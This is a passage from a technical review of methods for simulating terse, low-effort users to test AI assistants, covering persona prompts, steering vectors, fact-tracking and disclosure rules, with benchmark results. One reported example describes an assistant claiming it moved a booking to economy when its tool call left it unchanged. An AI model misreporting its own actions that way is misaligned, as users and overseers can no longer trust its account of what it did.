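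| Acquiescence | Accepting a wrong suggestion | Types "yeah" to "So you mostly use your phone at home?" | Barari and colleagues found something close to it in a chat survey |
| Taking the first acceptable answer | Taking the first option that seems fine | Is offered Basic, Annual and Traveller, and types "first one" | Analogy |
| Identical ratings | The same reply to everything | Types "all important" when asked to rate price, data, roaming and contract length | Analogy |
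| Leaving a question blank | Answering part of a message | Types "under 30" in reply to three questions | Real users do this, as the PITCH transcripts show, but no study has tied it to satisficing |
| Breaking off | Leaving the chat | Stops replying after the third question | Real users leave, and follow-up questions may have increased dropout in the chat survey |

According to Krosnick, survey respondents say "don't know" when they are avoiding the work of answering, but also when they feel torn, don't understand the question, or think they need to be an expert to have a view. When researchers ask them for an opinion anyway, the answers turn out to be valid. A simulated customer who types "idk, whatever" should therefore still have 20 GB of data in its goal and mention it if the assistant asks an easier question, such as "Do you usually run out before the end of the month?" The test would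 then separate assistants that ask an easier question from those that take "idk" as final and recommend the wrong plan.

People who read a list tend to pick something near the top, while people who hear one usually pick something near the end, because it's still fresh in their memory. A text assistant that lists the cheapest plan first would steer a hurried customer to that plan, and a voice assistant would steer them to whichever plan it mentions last. The preference for options near the top may not hold in a chat window, where the last option is often right above the box the user types in.

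A tester can check whether a simulated customer is choosing by position by running the same conversation several times with the plans in a different order. If it is, it will end up with a different plan each time. But language models have position biases of their own. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, used checks from survey research to test models that sorted 816 biomedical papers into categories. Changing the order of the options, or asking the question in reverse, changed 5–25% of the answers, and the largest model's answers changed least. If a simulated customer always takes the first plan, the cause may therefore be the model playing the customer rather than the persona prompt.

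Reversing a question can also reveal acquiescence. The tester can run the conversation once with "You'll want roaming, right?" and once with "You won't need roaming, right?" A customer who says "yeah" both times isn't judging the suggestion, like the 22% who agreed with a statement and its opposite. The tester can't do this cleanly with a real person, who would remember the first conversation, but a simulator can restart from the same point.

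Survey theory helps least with simulating users who leave a conversation early. Only four of the 141 articles in Roberts's review covered people who broke off a survey partway through. Simulator designers have to use chat data to decide when a simulated user gives up, because prompted simulators rarely end a conversation on their own.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Motivation is probably the biggest difference between survey respondents and the phone customer. Krosnick notes that some people agree to a survey more or less automatically, or to fulfil a course requirement, and careless answers have little consequence for them. The phone customer came with a goal and will pay every month for a bad choice. That should reduce satisficing on things the customer already cares about, such as price, but it may not help much with roaming, which they might not think about until their next trip.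 A simulated customer who is equally careless about both would be unrealistic, even if the overall level of carelessness were accurate.

Celino and Re Calegari point out that a survey starts with the machine asking and the person replying, while most chatbots wait for the person to start. Survey research therefore has nothing to offer on how a low-effort user words an opening request like "need a cheaper phone plan". It becomes relevant once the assistant asks clarifying questions, because the user is then answering a questionnaire, although one they can redirect at any time.

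Unlike a survey respondent, a user can also hand the decision to the assistant. Someone choosing a phone plan who types "you pick" is saving effort, but this may be sensible if the assistant knows more about phone plans than they do. The closest survey answer is "don't know", but it would be a mistake to treat the two as the same, because a good assistant might respond to "you pick" by choosing a plan and explaining why, and to "idk" by trying an easier question.

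A short reply may also be all that's needed. Krosnick describes conventions of everyday conversation that let people leave things unsaid because they expect the listener to fill in the rest. "No contract" is a complete answer to an offer with a twelve-month term, but "same as now" is harder to judge. On a survey about changing a policy, choosing to keep the current one can be a sign of strong satisficing. In the phone-plan chat, "same as now" is efficient if the assistant can look up the customer's current usage and close to useless if it can't, so the words alone don't show which kind of reply it is.

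One way to distinguish inattentive respondents from merely brief ones is to check whether their answers depend on the questions. Survey researchers do this by reversing the meaning of an item, because every answer on a rating scale is a single tick and length can't be used. A simulator therefore needs separate settings for brevity and inattention. Brief but attentive users should be common, given how little most people type. Inattentive users should be the exception, if survey rates are any guide.

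### Simulated interviewees checked against 450 people

Literature searches found no user simulator that builds on the 1991 formula and checks the result against people. Li uses satisficing theory, but to test models that label texts rather than to simulate users. The closest thing to a validated simulator of this kind comes from research on interviews, not surveys.

In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) built simulated interviewees to test AI interviewers, chatbots that question people for market research and social science. They first reviewed the literature on how people behave in interviews, found 20 characteristics that affect the result, and merged these into six traits: knowledge of the topic, understanding of the questions, ability to reflect on oneself, memory, length of answers, and willingness to share sensitive information. Each simulated person gets a low,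 medium or high level of each trait.

A language model then writes 200 memories to suit each person. Six contain things the interviewer is supposed to find out, and the other 194 are unrelated to the interview. When the interviewer asks a question, a program retrieves the five memories closest to it in meaning. The program adds random noise to the search in an amount that depends on the person's memory level, so a forgetful person sometimes misses the relevant memory. The model writes a reply based on those five memories, the conversation so far, and the six traits.

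This is similar to Krosnick's four steps, although Ivey and colleagues don't use his model. Understanding affects comprehension, the noisy search corresponds to retrieval, and answer length and willingness to share shape the response. None of the traits represents motivation, so none makes a simulated person try less hard on a difficult question or tire after 20 minutes. The project also leaves out hostile participants because they are rare and hard to simulate.

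To test whether the simulation predicted results with real people, Ivey and colleagues ran five existing AI interviewers on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and generative AI at work. On each topic, each interviewer interviewed 30 real people (450 in total) and 30 simulated people. Across 12 measures, such as how much relevant material an interviewer drew out, the average correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.86. Ten measures had correlations of 0.74 or higher. The weakest were how comfortable people felt (0.60) and how they rated the experience (0.67), and the simulated scores for both were too low.

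These results are strong but have some limits. Each correlation rests on 15 points, one for each pairing of interviewer and topic. The correlations show that interviewers who did better with people also tended to do better with simulated people, but they could be high even if the simulated scores were all too high or too low. Ivey and colleagues fixed the design before the comparison, except for the mix of traits, which they set to match what the real participants reported about themselves. The simulation therefore used some information about the people it was predicting. A company testing a new assistant wouldn't have those self-reports unless it surveyed its customers first.

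Both real and simulated participants got annoyed when the interviewer kept repeating a question. One real participant complained that it was the sixth time, and a simulated one that it was "like five times now". When a question made them uncomfortable, real participants often didn't tell the interviewer, but reported the question with a button or left a note afterwards. Simulated ones tended to object openly, and the interviewer then moved on. A simulator of a low-effort customer would make the equivalent mistake if it wrote "i don't feel like explaining my travel plans" when a real person would just type "sometimes" and leave the assistant to work out that it needs to ask again.

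## Making a simulator low-effort with prompts, personas and steering

The easiest way to make a helpful language model act like a low-effort user is to describe one in its prompt. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* does this with an "Impatient" user. The simulator has to write a few words or one sentence at a time, skip "please" and "thank you", complain when the assistant is wordy, and elaborate only if an answer is completely wrong. When the assistant asks a clarifying question, the simulator can answer briefly or deflect with "just guess" or "pick one".

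The deflection rule matters most for a test because it lets the phone-plan customer answer a direct question about roaming with "just guess", and then even a persistent assistant can't be sure of finding the right plan. The prompt also asks for irritation, which a tired customer may not bother to show. A separate prompt asks for typos in about one word in five, so a tester can at least vary those independently.

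A model prompted to act as a low-effort user sometimes goes back to polite full sentences, its strong default. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found simulated users polite in 99.84% of conversations and real users in 4.71%. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short when it played the user, compared with 29.0% of people's messages.

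At other times the model overacts. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) compared how different models respond to the emotional instructions in τ-bench's tasks. Told that it was extremely distraught, Llama 3-70b added stage directions such as "sobbing" between asterisks, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." A tester who switches simulator models therefore gets a different customer from the same prompt. The emotional instructions, which were meant to make the customer difficult, also made GPT-5-mini wordier. Its messages averaged 1,218 characters with them and 514 without.

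### A template for a non-expert

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the customer's persona separate from the task instruction. It has one expert persona and one non-expert persona, and either can be used with any task. The full prompt is u = f(p, i), where p is the persona and i is the task instruction. When only the persona changes, a difference in the results comes from the persona.

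Each instruction in the non-expert template blocks one of the model's assistant habits, or keeps the task solvable.

| Instruction to the model | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Play a "clueless, casual" user who doesn't fully understand the AI system | Stops the model from writing like someone who knows which facts an assistant needs |
| Speak casually, like a person unsure how to talk to an AI | Discourages polished sentences |
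| Be brief and give only part of the information | Prevents front-loading |
| Share only details related to the latest question | Keeps an answer about budget from also mentioning roaming |
| Never volunteer reasons or background | Removes hints from which the assistant could guess the rest |
| Give the full picture only if the assistant asks directly | Lets a persistent assistant still succeed |
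| Always omit some details and key context | Repeats the point forcefully, since the model tends to be complete |

Before each message, the model writes a private reflection on the state of the conversation and what to say next. Both personas share rules that forbid the model from adding or skipping tasks, or from treating the assistant's suggestions as finished actions.

Some of these instructions conflict. The template requires the model to always leave out key context, while the shared rules forbid it from skipping anything in the task. Chong and colleagues checked 16 conversations per persona by hand and found that the non-expert had missed or broken its instructions in two and the expert in one. The conflict may have contributed to these errors, but the sample is very small.

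The template also mixes ignorance with low effort. One simulated non-expert wrote "Hey, um, can you check what my reminder is for today?" and apologised for forgetting an email address. A tired person would leave out the "um" and the apology. The simulated user also never gives up, because the model playing the user may end the conversation only when the assistant has finished everything.

Chong and colleagues used the two personas to test six assistants on tasks from τ²-Bench and from ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as setting reminders. After every turn, a judge model marked which parts of the task the assistant had completed. Looking only at the best of 20 runs hid the difference between the personas. On the easy airline tasks, GPT-4.1's best runs completed everything with both, but it made progress faster with the expert. The area under its progress curve, which is larger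 when an assistant completes parts of the task early, was 0.99 with the expert and 0.81 with the non-expert.

Some of that slowdown is unavoidable, since a customer who gives one fact at a time needs more turns however good the assistant is. Average progress across all runs is a better measure of the assistants. On the full set of airline tasks, it fell from 0.67 with the expert to 0.36 with the non-expert for Mistral Nemo, but only from 0.80 to 0.77 for GPT-5. For GPT-4o mini it was 0.53 with both. Assistants sometimes did better with the non-expert, because some experts put everything in their first message and the assistant then made things up.

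These results come from tests in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. On the full airline set, with GPT-4.1 also as the assistant, the area under the curve was 0.85 for the expert and 0.68 for the non-expert. When GPT-5 played the customer instead, the figures were 0.85 and 0.83. The same template almost failed to produce a non-expert with GPT-5, which fits Naous and colleagues' finding that better assistants are worse at simulating users.

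### Searching for realistic personas

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* uses a search to write personas. The search starts with a short program that calls a language model in two stages. The model first reads the task and proposes up to ten users at once, so it can give each a different combination of traits. It then expands each sketch into 150 to 250 words on how that person talks, which the program adds to the simulator's usual prompt.

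The search then has to find out which personas resemble people. The researchers run the conversations and reduce each user's messages to 19 numbers, including words per turn, the share of very short messages, and how much identifying information comes in the first message. They combine two scores:

score = λ_h × human-likeness + λ_b × coverage, with λ_h + λ_b = 1

Human-likeness is the probability, according to a classifier, that a person wrote the messages. Coverage measures the overlap between the simulated and real users, and it is high when every user in each group has a similar one in the other. Without it, the search could settle on a group of nearly identical curt users. A language model then edits the program, using the scores and a written critique of the best and worst conversations, and the cycle repeats up to 70 times.

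On τ²-Bench's shop tasks, with Qwen3 playing the customer, the combined score was 0.08 for the default simulator, 0.19 for the program before the search and 0.69 for the program after it. Real people scored 0.78. Just asking for varied personas therefore achieved little. On the WildChat data, personas that a model wrote in one go matched real users slightly worse than the default simulator did.

The search replaced general labels like "terse" with concrete instructions, such as answering one requested field at a time or leaving order numbers out of the first message. Real people averaged 9.2 words per message, compared with 11.4 for the evolved personas and 54.6 for the default simulator. Sixteen raters read 87 conversations without knowing the source. They judged the evolved personas to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator.

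Much of this human-likeness is brevity. In one version the researchers analysed, short messages and words per turn account for about half of the classifier's weight. The people the classifier learned from in the shop and airline tests were also acting out the benchmark's tasks, with none of their own money at stake.

The researchers also fine-tuned an assistant on conversations with the evolved users and had 36 people try it. It succeeded in 36.4% of chats, compared with 29.5% for an assistant fine-tuned only on conversations with default users. With about 120 chats for each assistant, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

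A simpler compromise is to write the personas by hand and take only their proportions from data. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, does this with users who describe a problem either clearly or vaguely. It uses records of real coding sessions to set how often each type appears.

### Copying the habits of recorded users

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the messages of individual WildChat users and write up to 15 commands for imitating each one, with examples from that person's messages. One command is to leave off the final punctuation in one-line replies, and an example is "make it shorter and 4 sentences". The examples show how strong each habit is. According to Zhu and colleagues, commands alone can lead the model to caricature the user.

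The prompt puts this style guide after the task and gives it the highest priority, so the customer says what the task requires in the style the guide sets. Zhu and colleagues found this emphasis necessary because weaker models otherwise acknowledged the persona but kept writing polished text.

To test the 7,275 resulting profiles, they recreated 600 real conversations with and without the matching profile. GPT-4o then judged whether the simulated user matched the real one on five dimensions. The overall match rate rose from 24.2% without the profile to 45.3% with it. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way, which raised both overall rates. On the other four dimensions (manner, wording, information-sharing and pacing), the average match rate rose from about 7% to 33%.

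Wording was still the hardest to copy, at 26.2%. To keep answers from leaking into the test, Zhu and colleagues had removed any examples from the conversation they were recreating, which left many users with only commands. Wording matched worst in the group of conversations with the most such users. GPT-4o played the user, the assistant and the judge, so people may see the match differently. WildChat's heavy users are also a poor source of low-effort habits.

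The average effect on assistants' scores was small. Zhu and colleagues ran τ-bench with GPT-4.1 as the assistant and six models as the customer. Compared with plain task instructions, the recorded styles lowered success by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shop tasks. But across three runs with different random profiles, each simulator's results varied by about 8 points on airline tasks and 6 on shop tasks. The effect differed by customer model, from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5.

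### Steering a trait inside the model

A model can drift away from anything written in its prompt. Steering acts on its activations instead, the long lists of numbers with which each layer of the model represents each piece of text. He, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait and push the model along it as it writes:

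1. They collect four pairs of replies to the same messages, one reply with the trait and one without it. For low effort, a pair might answer "How much data do you use?" with "20ish" and with "About 20 GB a month, a bit more when I travel."
2. They run both replies through the model and average the activations over each reply, at one layer.
3. They subtract the plain reply's average from the other's, then average the differences over the n pairs. This gives the trait vector, v = (1/n) Σ (P_trait − P_plain).
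4. They repeat this for every layer, generate sample conversations, and ask five people which layer shows the trait most clearly.
5. While the model plays the customer, they add the vector to its activations: h ← h + αv. A larger α makes the trait stronger, and adding several vectors combines traits.

One pair was too few, and using more than four gave no further improvement. The method needs access to the model's internals, so He and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download.

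The vector captures every difference between the replies, including unintended ones. The "confused" replies include "This is ridiculous" and one in which a customer dismisses a secure link as a scam, so that vector probably contains a good deal of anger. The study covers impatience, confusion, skepticism and incoherence, and defines impatience as growing pressure to act, which is not the same as typing little. It has no vector for low effort, so its results are evidence only from related traits.

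He et al. compared steering against prompting and against fine-tuning on about 13,000 labelled examples. Each method produced 240 ten-turn conversations, and human raters compared the first four user messages with the last four.

| Human raters' judgement | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait faded | 94.3% | 65.7% | 22.9% |
| Trait stayed the same | 1.3% | 5.0% | 24.8% |
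| Trait grew stronger | 4.4% | 29.4% | 52.4% |
| Raters spotted the more intense of two versions | 75.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Raters named both traits in a combination | 37.9% | 51.9% | 62.5% |

The fading of prompted traits is the most important result for low-effort users, since a customer who starts curt and becomes helpful by the sixth message makes the test easy again. But the comparison between prompting and steering isn't clean, because GPT-4.1 wrote the prompted messages and Llama wrote the steered ones. Steering's advantage was also smaller with Qwen3-8B, where steered traits faded in 62.6% of conversations, compared with 72.6% for fine-tuned ones. Steering tends to overshoot, too, since the trait grew in about half of the Llama conversations. A customer might well get more impatient, but that should depend on how the assistant behaves.

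To measure the effect on assistants, He and colleagues steered the customers in τ-bench and in two new settings, telecoms and telehealth. The table shows the percentage change in each assistant's score, averaged over the four traits.

| Assistant | Airline | Shop | Telecoms and telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | −13.2 | −2.1 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −28.1 | −12.8 |
| Kimi K2 | −8.7 | −30.0 | −12.2 |
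| GPT-5 | −20.4 | −39.6 | −19.9 |

The paper's summary gives 46% as the largest fall, but impatience alone cut GPT-5's shop score by 62.6%, compared with only 2.6% for GLM-4.5. No single trait was hardest everywhere.

He and colleagues attribute many failures to assistants that don't persist when a customer holds back information. In their example, a skeptical customer complains about having to give details but supplies a user ID. The assistant then reports moving a booking to economy, though its database call left the booking in business class. The assistant was clearly at fault there, but other failures may come from the simulated customer, since a small model under steering can lose track of its own goal.

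### Short messages that reveal everything

A simulator can be curt for the whole conversation and still make the assistant's task easy. If told only to be brief, it could open with "under 30, 20gb, no contract, roaming". That message is six lowercase words with no greeting, but it states the whole goal, so the assistant would have nothing left to ask.

Style scores can miss differences in behavior between simulated and real users. On WildChat, the evolved personas in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reached a human-likeness score of 0.99, but their match with real users on information disclosure fell from 62.9% to 56.4%.

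Terse personas can also reveal too little. One of Zhu and colleagues' customers had to cancel two specific bookings but wrote "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the assistant cancelled four. Pruksachatkun, Wu and Xiong (2025), in *Models are Worse at Persona-Following than You Think*, had a model play laptop shoppers with set preferences and found critical errors in 65% of 40 conversations. The shoppers struggled to state their preferences and dealbreakers, and to buy laptops that fitted them.

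Pruksachatkun and colleagues also list accepting the first suggestion too early as a sign of a faulty simulator. That check is sensible for most tests, but satisficing customers do accept early, so a designer simulating one has to drop it. The designer still needs a record of which facts the customer has revealed, because message length doesn't show this.

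## Controlling what the simulated user reveals and when

Low effort affects what users reveal and when, as well as how they write. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* measures this with a front-loading ratio, the share of a task's key details that arrive in the user's first message. For the four phone-plan facts, a first message of "under 30, 20gb, no contract, roaming" has a ratio of 1, and "need a cheaper phone plan" has a ratio of 0. To calculate or control the ratio, a program needs a list of the facts and a record of which ones the user has given.

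### Tracking the facts

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built a simulator around such a record. They started from τ-bench's simulated customer, with GPT-4.1-mini in the role, and added several language-model helpers:

1. Before the conversation, they split the customer's goal into separate facts. For a τ-bench customer who wants to change a flight, the facts are the user ID, the route, the new date, the cheapest economy fare and where the refund should go.
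2. After each customer message, a state tracker receives the conversation, the message and a numbered list of facts the customer hasn't given yet. It returns the numbers of the facts in the message, and the program crosses them off.
3. If the simulator tries to end the conversation while facts remain, a "Rest Provider" keeps the customer's last message and adds a sentence containing everything that is missing.
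4. If no facts remain, an ending verifier checks that the customer has really finished. One customer wrote "Yes, please go ahead and proceed with the booking" and left in the same message, before the assistant could book anything. The verifier deletes an end marker like that one, and the conversation continues.

The Rest Provider keeps every task solvable, but it also hides an assistant's failure to ask for missing facts, which a low-effort test should catch. If the phone customer says "ok" to Basic and tries to leave, the Rest Provider would turn the message into something like "ok, but I also need roaming and no contract". An assistant that never asked about travel would then get the roaming requirement anyway. To penalise that assistant, a designer could keep the tracker and drop the Rest Provider, so that the customer leaves and the record shows which facts were missing and whether the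 assistant had asked for them.

Shim and colleagues also check each finished conversation and rerun it if the customer left out any fact. The check flagged 37 of 1,230 conversations (3.0%), but 18 of those were checker errors, such as not recognising "Visa" as a credit card. Ten more involved backup preferences that never came up, for example because the customer got the first flight they asked for. The remaining nine left out background remarks like "I'm getting into gaming". The check also excludes customers who leave early, since the program would rerun every conversation they abandoned.

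### Four kinds of difficult customer

The simulator can add four behaviours to the cooperative customer:

- Unavailable services: the customer asks for things the assistant can't do, such as reserving a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. A model reads the list of the assistant's tools and adds three such requests to the goal.
- Tangents: the customer chats about unrelated interests, drawn from a random persona, and complains if the assistant ignores them.
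- Impatience: the customer may get angry when the assistant reports a failure, or when the tracker shows that the customer has given every fact and the job still isn't done. The chance of an outburst rises each time, and after the first one the customer stays cynical.
- Incomplete messages: the customer sends something very short, like "Book train, 2", or a message cut off partway, like "I want to res".

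Only the last of these is low effort, and it includes both short and cut-off messages. A model makes a short message by rewriting a normal one in the style of five real examples from chatbot logs, with an instruction to preserve the information, so the short message contains as many facts as the original. Cut-off messages do withhold facts, because the tracker treats anything lost in the cut as unsent and the customer has to send it again.

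Shim and colleagues tested five assistants from 2024 and 2025 on 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 tasks from MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about booking trains, hotels and restaurants. They ran each task four times. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

| Test | Assistant | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Tangents | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
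| MultiWOZ | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| MultiWOZ | GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| MultiWOZ | Qwen3-235b | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| MultiWOZ | Qwen3-30b | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| MultiWOZ | Llama-3.1-70b | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| τ-bench | GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| τ-bench | GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
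| τ-bench | Qwen3-235b | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| τ-bench | Qwen3-30b | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| τ-bench | Llama-3.1-70b | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Tangents reduced success the most. Averaged over the ten rows, success fell 29.1% from its level with cooperative users when customers went on tangents, compared with 17.7% for incomplete messages, 12.3% for unavailable services and 10.6% for impatience. Talkative customers were therefore harder for these assistants than terse ones, though the terse ones still had to reveal everything eventually.

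Incomplete messages lowered performance by about 24% on MultiWOZ and 11% on τ-bench. Shim and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how assistants get their tool instructions. Their version of MultiWOZ makes the assistant look up the instructions for each booking tool, while τ-bench puts them all in the prompt. On MultiWOZ, Qwen3-30b invented 4.8 tool settings per conversation with the cooperative customer and 6.4 with the one who sent incomplete messages. On τ-bench, assistants almost never did this. The drop seems to come more from careless tool use after an incomplete message than from failing to ask for missing facts.

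Part of the gap between cooperative users and users who send incomplete messages also came from the limit of 30 steps per conversation. With a limit of 50 steps on MultiWOZ, Qwen3-30b's success with incomplete messages rose from 26.1% to 34.3% while its score with cooperative users barely changed, which closed more than a third of the gap. Shim and colleagues rightly stress that a gap remains, but a tester who kept the 30-step limit would have overstated it.

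Describing the same behaviours in a prompt had much less effect than adding modules to the simulator. When the simulated customer was impatient and wrote incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 92.4% of MultiWOZ tasks with the prompt-only simulator and 80.1% with the one that had the extra modules. Both simulators conveyed every fact on the first attempt in over 96% of conversations, so missing facts don't explain the difference.

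Training data can also leave a model worse at handling terse users. Shim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3b, on successful conversations with cooperative customers. It then succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers and 73.0% of customers who sent incomplete messages. The second figure rose to 82.3% when 30% of the training conversations were with customers of the second kind.

### Releasing facts only when the assistant raises them

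To test how well an assistant asks questions, a designer can have the simulated user reveal facts only in answer to the right ones. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user releases a hidden fact only when a question precisely matches it, and gives any other question a short deflection with no hint. It never volunteers anything and releases each fact once. "Any requirements for your meal?" gets only the one fact it matches, even if others are closely related. In the phone-plan test, "Anything else I should know?" would probably get "not really", and roaming would stay hidden until the assistant asked about travel.

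This is easy to repeat, but it's stricter than the students who used PITCH, who also gave constraints when they turned down a suggestion. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test of AI agents in finance, has a rule that allows for this:

S_t \ S_{t−1} ⊆ Q(a_t)

S_t is the set of facts the user has stated by turn t, and Q(a_t) is the set of facts the assistant asks about or proposes in that turn. The user's reply can therefore add only facts the assistant has just raised. If the assistant offers the Annual plan, it has raised contract length, so the customer can say "no contract". The formula sets only an upper limit, so a customer who answers one of three bundled questions also satisfies it.

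The FINCOSMOS simulator receives this rule in its prompt, and a separate program then measures which facts the user actually stated. That check is sensible because models tend to reveal information too readily. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) reports that a simulated counselling client is hard to control when its prompt contains the full profile. The researchers therefore keep unrevealed items out of the prompt, so the model can't leak them. On each turn, a controller adds one new item, adds nothing, or instructs the model to refuse.

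The simulated user should withhold only facts that its scenario contains. For example, the phone customer who says "idk, whatever" is withholding the 20 GB specified in its scenario. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulators to show 13 behaviours, including refusal to clarify, makes this restriction a rule.

When the simulated user reveals information only in response to questions, the tracker's record can also be used to score the assistant. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has coding agents question a simulated client about software to build from scratch. By the time the agents stopped asking, the client had fully disclosed an average of 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. These averages exclude conversations of unusual length.

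### Releasing facts at random

*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses chance to control what the simulated user discloses. Its assistants plan trips to American national parks for a customer played by GPT-5. One customer opens by asking for the cheapest six nights near Death Valley in August for under $1,400, and later adds that the hotel must be within 40 km of the park and have air conditioning.

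On each turn, the program randomly decides whether to release another requirement, with a probability of 0.4–0.6 for slow customers, 0.6–0.8 for medium ones and 0.8–1.0 for fast ones. Each speed applies to a third of customers. The prompt doesn't list hidden requirements, so an assistant seems to gain nothing by asking about them. This rule therefore tests how well the assistant revises a plan when requirements arrive late, rather than how well it asks questions.

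Random release treats every assistant alike. Qin and colleagues found the same spread of disclosure times for every assistant, so they could fairly compare how many extra turns each one needed after the customer had revealed everything. Attention is a separate setting, with half the customers reliably noticing when a plan breaks a requirement and the other half often overlooking it, like the customer who says "ok" to Basic.

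The model that writes the messages still makes mistakes. Human reviewers read 198 messages and found that 4.0% failed to reveal information as instructed and 6.1% contained invented facts.

Assistants found the best trips less often when customers took more turns to reveal all their requirements. Qin and colleagues attribute this to slow disclosure, but they grouped the conversations by the number of turns disclosure took, which also depends on how many hidden requirements the task has. Tasks with more requirements may be harder. Since customers' disclosure speeds were random, comparing slow customers directly with fast ones would separate the two explanations.

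### How many turns a slow customer needs

Random release also interacts badly with a turn limit. Suppose the phone customer has four facts to give, releases at most one per turn with probability p, and the test stops after six turns. All four facts arrive if at least four of the six random draws succeed. (Once the customer has nothing left to release, further successes change nothing.) The chance of exactly k successes is the binomial formula:

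P(X = k) = C(6, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(6 − k)

C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the six turns succeed. The table uses the midpoints of the fast and slow ranges in COMPASS.

| Successes | Ways | Fast, p = 0.9 | Slow, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1² = 0.098 | 15/64 = 0.234 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 0.354 | 6/64 = 0.094 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.9⁶ = 0.531 | 1/64 = 0.016 |
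| At least 4 | | 0.984 | 22/64 = 0.344 |

The fast customer reveals all four facts in about 98% of runs and the slow one in about 34%. If the assistant needs all four and doesn't guess, its average score with slow customers can't exceed about 34%. Its score could therefore fall from 95% to 33% even though it made almost no mistakes, and a tester might wrongly conclude that it handles slow customers badly.

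The benchmark's repeat measure makes this worse. The chance that two runs both give the assistant all four facts is 0.344², or about 12%. Over eight runs it's about 0.02%, so even a perfect assistant would have a pass^8 close to zero.

Even 34% is too high if the last fact arrives on the sixth turn and the assistant still has to suggest a plan and get the customer's approval. If all four facts have to arrive by the fifth turn, the figures fall to 92% for the fast customer and 19% for the slow one.

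A slow customer who reveals the next of four facts with probability p = 0.5 each turn takes 4/0.5 = 8 turns on average to reveal them all, but an eight-turn limit still cuts off 36% of runs before the last fact. For at least 95% of runs to deliver all four facts, the limit has to be at least 6 turns at p = 0.9, 9 at p = 0.7 and 13 at p = 0.5.

The ceiling also depends on which facts are needed to identify the right plan. Every plan in the invented catalogue has at least 20 GB, so the data requirement doesn't rule out any plan, and the other three facts are enough to identify Traveller. If the facts come in random order, the slow customer supplies those three within six turns in 27/64, or 42%, of runs. A designer should calculate the ceiling for the actual task before choosing a limit, and can report results separately for the runs in which the assistant got the facts it needed.

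None of this applies when the simulated user reveals facts only in response to questions. An assistant that asks four good questions gets four facts in four turns, so running out of turns is usually the assistant's fault.

### Giving each fact a cost

*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sorts facts into levels by sensitivity. In its airline tasks, basic booking details count for 1 point, the customer's goals and constraints for 2, and identifiers such as a reservation number for 4. The simulated user reveals the least sensitive information that answers the question, goes to a higher level only if the assistant is stuck, and labels each reply with the highest level it used. The assistant should complete the task while keeping the total points low.

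A refusal or an "I don't know" counts as 3, which is more than stating the goal. This makes sense as a penalty for a wasted question, but it means the scale no longer measures only sensitivity. Level 5 is a stranger choice because it contains the criteria for passing the task. Those criteria are in the simulator's prompt, so a simulated user trying to help a stuck assistant could give it the answers.

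For a low-effort customer, the rating for each fact should reflect how much work the customer must do to provide it. The phone customer's budget would rate low because they already know it, and their monthly data use would rate high because they'd have to look it up. Their roaming needs aren't sensitive, but the customer has to think about next year's holidays to work them out.

Three of the four personas Ma and colleagues use come close to this, because whether they answer depends on how the assistant asks. One answers only simple, general questions, one answers only multiple-choice questions, and one refuses any message containing more than one question. The multiple-choice customer says "I don't know" when asked "How much data do you use?" but replies "B" when asked to pick between under 10 GB, 10 to 30 GB, and over 30 GB. This is the closest any of these release rules comes to Krosnick's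 point that difficult questions get worse answers.

Ma and colleagues also measured how much missing information hurts performance. On software repair tasks, they scored from 0 to 1 how closely each assistant's fix matched the correct one, first when the assistant had to ask for details and then when it had the full description from the start.

| Assistant | Has to ask | Full description | Tasks in which it asked at least once, when it had to ask |
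|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.135 | 0.387 | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.031 | 0.329 | 80% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.135 | 0.317 | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.035 | 0.285 | 73% |

They conclude that missing information is the main bottleneck. The gap is large, but its cause is unclear. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked at least one question in every task and still recovered only part of the information it needed. It may have asked poor questions, or the personas may have refused to answer too many reasonable ones.

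### Making the assistant earn the facts

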